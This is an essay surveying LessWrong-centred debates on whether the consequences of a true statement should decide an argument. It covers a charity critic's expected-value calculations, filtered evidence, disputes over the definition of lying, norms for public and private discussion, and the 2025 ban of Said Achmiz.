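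Her opponent didn't see why it mattered what kind of move it was. In the opponent's view, a speaker who is given reason to think that speaking is doing damage should reconsider, and can use a stock reply if the point isn't worth pursuing. Waiting until afterwards also has a drawback, because the damage may already have happened.

The two policies are similar in practice, since under both the listener can raise a worry and the speaker can decline to discuss it. They differ in what onlookers should infer from a refusal. Taylor thinks they should infer nothing about whether the original claim is true. Her opponent thought that if people were treating a refusal as evidence, the mistake would be easy to correct. It may not be easy in the town square, because Quinn's "I win by default" works only on a crowd that counts an unanswered accusation against Carter.

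### An example in which speaking does harm

Jeff Kaufman argued in *Appeals to Consequences* (2019) that the puppy charity is a poor test of the rule because Carter's statement does good. A culture in which people check what charities achieve is worth far more than one charity's income this year. An organisation that recommends animal charities would also direct donations away from better ones if it believed the figure of 2,170. If a rival saves a puppy for every $2,000, a donor with $100,000 who trusts the $553 figure will save 11 or 12 puppies instead of 50. Readers may therefore side with Carter just because Carter is right about the consequences, so their agreement doesn't show whether the rule holds when a true statement does harm.

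Kaufman instead imagines a researcher whose small study of a new infant vaccine finds raised autism rates among the children who received it. Many people already hold the false and harmful belief that vaccines cause autism. Further research might uncover a mistake, or it might confirm the result and lead the developers to abandon the vaccine. But if the press runs headlines that scientists "finally admit" the link, parents may refuse unrelated vaccines and people may die of measles. Kaufman thinks the researcher should tell regulators, colleagues and possible funders, but avoid the mainstream press. He thinks speakers should be more careful as their audience grows.

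Taylor replied that she had never proposed a duty to inform everyone. She argued that the researcher should think about the consequences of publishing only after revising the belief that makes it look harmful. The study is some evidence against that belief, and other researchers may have been hiding similar results. The researcher might still think the result looks like a fluke and share it with other academics but not with newspapers.

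Suppose the researcher had put the chance that this vaccine causes autism at 1 in 1,000, and that the result is twenty times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. The chance is now about 2%, which is much too low to justify a headline but high enough to justify a larger trial. A researcher who first thought about the risk of measles, and never revised the original estimate, might leave the study unpublished.

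Kaufman and Taylor thus give the researcher much the same advice. Their advice is consistent with the rule, which leaves speakers free to choose what they say and to whom. The rule would matter more at a laboratory meeting where a colleague responded to the data by warning about measles, because the warning would not help the others find out whether the vaccine is safe.

### When the critic is only 55% sure

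Another commenter wished that Quinn had made a better argument, based on Carter's uncertainty. Carter has some evidence against the charity, but people Carter trusts think well of it, and Carter's confidence that it is incompetent and dishonest depends on both. Carter should speak up if that confidence is 90%, but at 55% there is a 45% chance that Carter has misread the evidence and is about to damage a good charity's reputation. Wei Dai, who had taken part in the debate behind the dialogue, said that part of this was close to what he had written there.

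Suppose that exposing a bad charity is worth 100 points and wrongly accusing a good one costs 150. If p is the probability that Carter is right, the expected value of speaking is

100p − 150(1 − p) = 250p − 150.

This is above zero only if p is more than 60%. It is 75 points when p is 90% and −12.5 when p is 55%, so at 55% Carter should say nothing if the only alternative is to accuse the charity.

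The commenter suggested asking the charity first and going public only if it can't explain itself. Suppose a good charity can clear up the discrepancy 80% of the time, while a bad one manages a convincing excuse 10% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, 550 of the charities are bad and 450 are good, and 495 of the bad ones and 90 of the good ones fail to give a convincing explanation. A charity that fails to give one therefore has about an 85% chance of being bad, well above the threshold.

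| What Carter does at 55% confidence | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 |
| Accuses the charity at once | −12.5 |
| Asks first, and accuses it only if it has no explanation | 36 |

Asking has drawbacks, since a dishonest charity could use the time to hide records or lean on former employees. On these numbers, asking is still the best choice unless the drawbacks subtract more than 36 points. The commenter also suggested milder wording, such as asking publicly whether anyone can make sense of the charity's figures. If that reduced the gain to 80 and the loss to 50, the threshold would fall to 38%, and Carter could ask that question straight away.

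None of this breaks Taylor's rule as long as Carter does the calculation privately. Quinn could even help with most of it during the argument, because "Have you asked the charity?" and "Do those former employees hold a grudge?" are questions about whether the figure of 138 is correct. Only the reminder that a false accusation would do more harm than a correct one would do good is about consequences, and Carter could have thought of that alone.

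### Knowledge that is dangerous because it is true

A commenter raised a more extreme case from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering that anyone could build a nuclear weapon from a few ordinary objects. Szilard realizes that he must keep this secret, but also that others are bound to have the same idea and that any inventive science student will soon be able to work it out. The real Szilard did try to persuade fellow physicists not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions.

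Taylor's circle doesn't arise with the bomb. Better evidence from Carter weakened Quinn's reason for silence about the charity, whereas better evidence that a bomb method works strengthens the case for silence, because a working method is much more dangerous. If Szilard revises his beliefs first and then considers consequences, as Taylor advises, he will decide to keep the method secret.

He may then keep quiet under her rule, and physicists may adopt a norm against publishing such methods. But a colleague might start explaining the discovery to a lecture hall before anyone has thought of a norm. A listener who realizes what is coming would need to interrupt, and if changing the subject requires everyone's consent, the lecturer can refuse. A community could agree in advance that anyone may interrupt when a speaker seems about to reveal a means of mass killing. That is a general norm, so it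 fits the rule, but it also lets listeners stop an argument because of its consequences, which is what Taylor wanted to prevent. It is tolerable because it covers so few statements, and Quinn could not use it to object to the number 138.

### May consequences decide what counts as a lie?

Quinn says that the charity's staff might be guilty of motivated reasoning, or believing something because they want to, but that this is "totally different" from lying. Taylor had used words such as "lie" more broadly, and the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Against Lie Inflation*. He wanted to reserve "lie" for statements the speaker knows to be false. If the word also covered unconscious bias, he argued, people would accuse each other of lying where they now suggest a bias, and the accused would get angry and stop listening.

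Davis replied in October 2019 with *Maybe Lying Doesn't Exist*. He called Alexander's prediction about anger an appeal to consequences, which he considered as invalid for deciding a category's boundaries as for deciding a simple fact. He applied the Litany of Tarski to a man named Elijah, saying that if Elijah is lying, he wants to believe that Elijah is lying. Elijah may be furious to hear it, which is a reason not to tell him. But if Elijah misleads people who trust him when he could reasonably have avoided it, redefining a word doesn't make his behaviour less deceptive.

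Davis added that people can narrow the meaning of "lying" as well as broaden it. He quoted Ruby Bloom, who had worked at a company where staff told clients that it already had features it didn't. Bloom thought they told themselves this wasn't lying.

The essay's title comes from a more speculative objection. The usual definition of a lie requires a conscious intention to deceive. If most people who say convenient falsehoods never consciously form that intention, the definition leaves out much of what people call lying. Davis didn't try to prove this psychological claim, and there are plenty of clear counterexamples. Alexander mentioned guilty criminals who claim innocence, and another commenter described an employee who is late and makes up a meeting with a different boss.

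Alexander answered that an appeal to consequences is a fallacy when reasoning about facts, but not when choosing definitions. If someone designing a programming language wants every line to end with a semicolon, it is fair to object that users will forget and their programs will crash. He thinks of words in the same way, as tools people made to understand each other, and holds that facts about the world only partly determine their boundaries. In this case, people have to decide how to divide three kinds of behaviour between "lie" and "not a lie".

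| | Intentional deception | Unintentional deception | Complete honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | lie | not a lie | not a lie |
| Taylor | lie | lie | not a lie |

Alexander preferred his grouping mainly because he thought most people already use it. Under an unfamiliar definition, someone could call Elijah a liar in the broad sense and then treat him as though he had lied in the narrow sense.

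Taylor answered that if people blame only conscious intent, those who can avoid noticing what they are doing will be free to deceive. Her example was a man who sells a false cure and says he was never conscious that it wouldn't work, although he had enough information to know. Wei Dai replied that conscious liars can plan their deceptions more carefully and do more damage, and that people punished for unconscious deception will often feel, sometimes correctly, that they were innocent. Taylor thought conscious liars were often easier to catch because they seem nervous, but neither she nor Wei Dai offered data.

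Taylor's argument is about consequences as much as Alexander's is. This is consistent with her own rule, because the meaning of a word is a general convention, and people may consider consequences when they choose one. They may not choose a definition in order to clear Elijah, and Davis's objection is decisive against anyone who does. It is less effective against Alexander, who was proposing a definition for everyone. After the two talked, Davis said he needed to explain more fully why he would accept the complaint about semicolons but reject some other appeals to consequences. He might count only effects on how well people understand each other, but another commenter observed that anger affects this too, since people too angry to think will understand less.

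The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains that philosophers treat how to define lying and whether lying is wrong as separate questions. Taylor could therefore call the charity's staff liars without implying that they are as guilty as a swindler. Alexander worries that listeners won't keep the two questions apart. The LessWrong post *on lies and liars* uses "liar" to describe a pattern of behaviour instead of a person's intentions or character. In this sense, calling someone a liar about a subject means predicting that listening to them about it will make your beliefs less accurate. Donors who believed the puppy charity overestimated its results nearly sixteenfold, whatever the staff were thinking when they published the figure.

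## Does the answer depend on the audience and the group?

Carter and Quinn argue in front of onlookers, which may be why they talk past each other for so long. Eli, a commenter on Taylor's dialogue, suggested that Carter acts as if they were working something out in private, while Quinn acts as if every sentence were a public statement. Eli thought people needed places for both. In private, they can explore any idea and find out which policies deserve support. In public, where listeners treat each argument as support for one side or the other, they should choose more carefully which true things to say.

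Eli worried that someone in a crowd would overhear one sentence of a complicated remark, simplify it and repeat it to friends as the speaker's opinion. Eli wasn't defending lies, but might stay quiet to avoid being misunderstood, or to avoid personal trouble even if people understood perfectly. Eli refused, however, to hide a point just because people would understand it correctly and then like a policy less. If a policy has real drawbacks, its supporters should admit them and explain why it is still worthwhile.

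By that standard Quinn's request fails, because donors who give less after hearing the figure of 138 have understood it. Eli would still have let Quinn ask to continue somewhere quieter, which Taylor's rule allows as long as Carter may decline.

Davis objected that private reasoning depends on public information. Someone trying to work out alone which cause most deserves support might consult an encyclopedia. If the encyclopedia omits anything that might give the wrong impression, the reader will go wrong, however freely they think. Friends who meet to talk frankly have the same problem, because they are mostly comparing things they have read, and few of them have checked anything themselves.

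### Three favourable reports

This kind of omission can badly mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose a donor thinks a charity is equally likely to be good or bad. An inspector's check comes out favourable two times in three if the charity is good, and one time in three if it is bad. Each favourable result therefore doubles the odds that the charity is good, and each unfavourable one halves them. A donor who reads three favourable reports goes from even odds to 8:1, or 89% confidence.

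Suppose the inspectors carried out nine checks but withheld six unfavourable results, perhaps out of concern for the puppies. The full record multiplies the odds by 8 and divides them by 64, which leaves odds of 1:8, or a probability of 11%. The donor has read only honest reports, but she has treated filtered evidence (evidence someone selected before she saw it) as the whole record.

Another commenter told Davis that this last step does most of the harm. On this view, it is better to teach people that public discussion is incomplete than to demand that everyone disclose everything. That can work if the donor knows enough about how the results are filtered. If she knows that the inspectors publish every favourable result and withhold every unfavourable one, and also knows how many checks they made, she can correct for the filtering completely.

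| Checks made | Unfavourable results withheld | Chance that the charity is good |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 89% |
| 5 | 2 | 67% |
| 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 7 | 4 | 33% |
| 9 | 6 | 11% |

Without that number, she learns very little from the three reports. If she thinks the inspectors were equally likely to make three checks or nine, whatever the charity was like, she ends up at about 52%, almost where she started. This is unfair to a charity that passed all three of its checks, because its record looks the same to her as one with the failures left out. In most real controversies she also wouldn't know whether people were withholding all the bad results or only the most embarrassing ones.

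Davis agreed that a good enough reasoner could correct for a filter, but he asked what happens when a group needs common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Donors who each privately discount the reports can't easily act together, because none of them can tell who else is discounting the reports. His opponent thought ordinary knowledge was enough most of the time.

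Correction also gets harder as the people who saw the full record die or move on. One commenter had drawn a general argument for free speech from Carter's complaint about Quinn's circular reasoning: people can't use a belief to justify shielding that same belief from evidence. Said Achmiz, a frequent critic of posts on LessWrong, tested this argument on laws against Holocaust denial, though he opposes them. It seemed wrong to him in that case because investigators had established the facts before any such law existed, and survivors knew them at first hand. The commenter agreed that strong unfiltered evidence can justify suppression, but replied that people who come later can't get that evidence, so fewer and fewer voters will have that justification.

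### The argument about global warming

The commenter who had recommended teaching people about filters believed that the prospect of advanced AI makes stopping global warming much less valuable than it would otherwise seem, but was willing never to say so. They expected many people who care about the climate to respond by doubting that advanced AI was coming, and accurate views on AI mattered far more to the commenter. They therefore thought that making the point would harm public understanding more than leaving it out.

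Davis called this marketing and tested the method on a different product. If you want people to drink Coke, and many of them are loyal to Pepsi, it is wise not to mention that Coke makes Pepsi less worth drinking. The advice works just as well for Coke, and for the same reasons, so it is a technique for getting more people to believe something, whether or not it is true. Davis contrasted it with telling people what actually convinced you, which lets them combine it with what they know and perhaps find your mistake.

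The commenter replied that leaving out an argument because it would make people reason badly is importantly different from leaving it out because it would give them a good reason to doubt your side. They imagined someone in control of a powerful technology who never looks into when it is safe to use, because they have vaguely heard that the whole subject is disreputable. It seemed reasonable to the commenter to avoid giving the subject that reputation.

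The difference is real, and Eli had relied on much the same one. But the speaker has to decide which listeners are reasoning badly. Suppose a climate scientist has strong evidence that cutting emissions will still matter a lot in fifty years. If advanced AI would make cutting emissions matter much less, that evidence counts against advanced AI arriving, and the scientist is right to become more doubtful that it will. A speaker who is sure about AI may mistake this doubt for loyalty to a cause, say nothing, and so never hear the evidence.

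### A calculator that can't show 13

Wei Dai suggested relaxing LessWrong's norm against debating particular political controversies in *Against Premature Abstraction of Political Issues* (2019). Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI on the site without readers associating him with other people's politics. He thought political conversations went better offline.

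Davis answered with an analogy about calculators in a society terrified of the number 13. An ordinary calculator is easier to build than one that does correct arithmetic but never displays 13, because the second needs everything the first has plus a restriction. He argued that a community that reasons well is likewise easier to build than one that reasons well without ever offending a particular authority.

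One commenter thought the extra restriction would be easy to add, because the manufacturer could build a normal calculator and have it show an error message whenever the answer was 13. People calculating cosines wouldn't notice, since a cosine is never greater than 1. Similarly, people discussing AI would seldom miss the forbidden politics. Davis replied that 13 can also be an intermediate result. Someone working out (6 + 7) + 1 in steps gets an error, although 6 + (7 + 1) gives 14. Another commenter added that the manufacturer can only install the error message because it already understands addition. Researchers who study human preferences or political conflict, both of which may matter for AI, are still trying to infer the rules from examples, and a single false example could mislead them.

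An error message at least shows the user that something is missing, which the charity inspectors' reports did not. A forum that openly bans a topic is therefore less misleading than one where only one side feels able to speak. One commenter passed on the rule that where people get punished for saying X, you shouldn't argue against X either, even if you think it's false, because the other side can't answer. If the inspectors had published nothing, the donor would have stayed at 50%, which is too high but only half as far from the correct 11% as the 89% she reached from the favourable reports.

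Davis was happy to move political topics to a separate public forum, but he objected to taking them offline because people who weren't present would learn nothing. When someone defended academics who speak cautiously in public but get everything right in private, he answered that the public pays for universities so that outsiders can have accurate information too. Private discussions may not protect the participants either. One commenter had attended a confidential discussion whose organiser later brought up in public what people had said.

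### Speaking to policymakers

During the exchange about global warming, Davis dismissed people who can't follow arguments as an audience that didn't matter. He asked what use it would be to persuade them of the right opinion, even if someone could, and whether anyone planned to solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend) by lobbying Congress. In 2024 a commenter replied in the thread that the plan now included lobbying for a ban on scaling up AI, to buy time for technical work.

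That undermines Davis's reason for ignoring how a wide audience will react, but filtering can still do harm. A legislator choosing between two bills is in much the same position as the donor, but has less time to find out what the reports left out.

*Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (Ngo, 2023) explains why people used to LessWrong's habits get into trouble with such audiences. Calling an outcome worse than a war only ranks the two in a philosophy seminar, but listeners in a policy debate may hear support for starting the war. They expect the speaker to mention any reasons he or she might have for not supporting it, such as a rule against starting wars, a fear of making other wars more likely, or a belief that nobody should act alone when so many people disagree about the facts. Ngo thinks the speaker may drop the point without being dishonest if giving those reasons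 takes more effort than the point is worth.

He thought these norms existed partly for bad reasons, since politicians avoid plain statements that opponents could attack. But he also saw good reasons for them, because a speaker can create a stereotype from true but unrepresentative examples, or trap an opponent into saying something the press will predictably misreport.

One commenter doubted that these were norms, arguing that most people mistake a supposition for the speaker's opinion because they can't keep all its parts in mind. The commenter's example was a sentence in Yudkowsky's *Time* article about being willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange to prevent dangerous AI development, which many readers took as a call for nuclear war. Someone replied that the wording was more to blame, because five minutes' thought would have shown that people would misread it. They recommended working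 out ideas where readers can follow the details, then summarizing them simply for everyone else.

This advice resembles Eli's proposal but avoids Davis's main objection to it, because the detailed discussion can be public too. A one-page summary of the nine inspections would serve the donor well if it noted that six were unfavourable and listed where to read the reports. She was misled because outsiders could not find the other reports.

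It may be hard for one website to both host the detailed discussion and campaign for a conclusion. In 2025 LessWrong decorated its homepage to promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman thought it would be good for people to read the book, but worried that the site seemed to be endorsing its message. He valued LessWrong as neutral ground, where people share norms for discussing ideas but can disagree about the ideas.

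### A citadel, and a room with a leader

In the comments on Taylor's dialogue, Achmiz proposed a "citadel" in which nobody may object to a statement because of its effects on the world outside. Members may use what they learn there to plan or campaign, but only outside the citadel. He would build it online and keep it separate from any existing community, so that members didn't arrive with a shared charity or employer to protect. He argued that if a group pursues truth only for the sake of some other goal, the two will eventually conflict and the group will give up truth.

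A reader who liked the idea of the citadel asked what problem it solved. The reader said that people usually find it hard to speak frankly because they have stakes in one another's projects, and that the citadel would work only by excluding such projects from the start. Achmiz agreed that it wasn't meant to help groups that already had such projects.

Trinley Goldenberg, whose exchange with Taylor had prompted Taylor's dialogue, agreed in *Appeal to Consequence, Value Tensions, And Robust Organizations* (2019) that hiding the truth about a goal almost never helps to achieve it. Goldenberg saw a harder case in conflicts between truth-seeking and something else that a group needs to function. In Goldenberg's dialogue, John keeps bringing up veganism in a community that values open discussion. Jill, its leader, accepts that his arguments are relevant and doesn't call them false, but she asks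 him to raise the subject less often in the main room because people are tired of it and she fears the group will split.

John points out that this lets one person silence anybody. Jill replies that the group records such conversations and shares them with everyone, that any member can hold her to the same values, and that she has earned people's trust. She refuses to draw up a list of restricted topics because a troublemaker could always find a divisive one that wasn't on it. Instead, she wants members to give equal weight to their own needs, those of the people they are talking to, and those of the group. John would rather be free to say anything and let others say anything to him, so Jill offers him a side room that works that way.

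Davis asked what would happen if Jill told a member called Jezebel that she was putting her own needs first, and Jezebel politely replied that she had already considered everyone's needs and was doing the right thing. Goldenberg imagined them talking it through with a facilitator until each could state the other's view. If they still disagreed, Jill would decide, and the recording would guide later cases. Achmiz asked what would happen if Jezebel still disagreed after Jill ruled against her. Goldenberg said it depended on the circumstances, and listed possibilities ranging from a committee reviewing Jill's leadership to a ban.

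Davis thought a robust institution needs a procedure that works when talking fails, such as a vote. He also thought people's expectations about that last step affect all the earlier ones. A recording of a friendly police officer offering a suspect coffee shows a pleasant conversation, but the suspect may be cooperating because a less friendly officer is next door. Goldenberg replied that a trusted leader is a procedure for breaking ties, and that shared values settle most disputes before they reach the leader. That describes how a healthy group avoids using its last resort, but it gives Jezebel little protection if the leader is wrong.

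The group could also fail by treating discomfort as proof of harm. Achmiz thought the group should consider real dangers, such as libel or the exposure of private information, but that people who felt unsafe when they were safe should deal with the feeling themselves. Goldenberg thought the feeling mattered too, because frightened people become defensive and reason badly.

Another commenter compared LessWrong's commitment to truth with a hospital's commitment to saving lives. A hospital may still refuse an expensive heart transplant so that it can buy equipment or let its staff rest, and the forum might likewise need to limit some discussions. Davis thought this justified choosing which truths to study, but he thought misleading people for the sake of greater knowledge was more like chemotherapy, a poison that doctors should give only with solid evidence that the patient has the right kind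 of cancer. He accepted that saying something true could sometimes leave people knowing less overall, but he expected most claims that this would happen to be excuses for cowardice or self-protection.

Goldenberg later became more sceptical of recording everything and thought the practice suited private groups that choose their members carefully. The rule about balancing needs seemed better suited to open groups.

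### LessWrong's decision about Achmiz

Davis's question about Jezebel arose in practice in August 2025, when LessWrong's head administrator, Oliver Habryka, announced in *Banning Said Achmiz* (2025) that he was banning Achmiz for three years. The ban followed nearly a decade of warnings and arguments. Habryka credited Achmiz with helping to keep the site from becoming a place where people only praise each other, but objected to the cumulative effect of his comments. He guessed that a critical comment takes about a fifth as long to write as an adequate reply, so a persistent critic can exhaust almost any author. He said that Achmiz's questions also implied that authors who didn't answer deserved a worse reputation, and that some people stopped posting as a result.

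Habryka held commenters partly responsible for what many readers consistently take them to imply, especially if the implication helps the commenter in a dispute. He admitted that this conflicts with the decoupling norms he considers crucial to the site, and said he had no perfect resolution.

Taylor's rule doesn't forbid such a ban, since it leaves room for general norms about behaviour. But members need to know a norm before they can follow it, and Habryka derived some of his guidelines from this case while deciding it. Achmiz had at least received specific warnings and, in 2023, a three-month limit on his comments.

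Habryka had considered appointing independent judges, but he thought good ones would be hard to find and that committees seldom work hard on decisions they don't have to answer for. He preferred to take personal responsibility. People who disagree can argue with him, leave (loudly, he hopes, so that others notice), or try to persuade Yudkowsky or the board of his organisation to replace him. This makes him a trusted leader of the kind Goldenberg described, though he can be removed and no independent body hears appeals against his decisions.

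In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, Davis (2026) argued that the ban contradicted the values Habryka had praised. He wrote that an honest author should welcome a question that exposes a mistake, and that anyone can downvote and ignore a bad question. He also thought the ban was unnecessary because established authors could already block Achmiz from commenting on their own posts, as eight users had done, while everyone else could still hear from him. Habryka had said this wasn't enough because Achmiz publicly criticised authors who blocked him. Davis reviewed those criticisms and found them reasonable.

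The two also disagreed about how many authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka had named Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich among those Achmiz discouraged. But when Davis asked, Alexander couldn't remember any personal experience of Achmiz, and Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression had turned positive. Davis also quoted several authors who found Achmiz unpleasant, including one who had withheld a post because of him. Habryka said he would have made the same decision even if no authors had complained.

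Neither of them can count the posts that people never wrote because they dreaded Achmiz's questions. Until the ban ends in 2028, readers also won't be able to count the mistakes that he would have pointed out and nobody else did.
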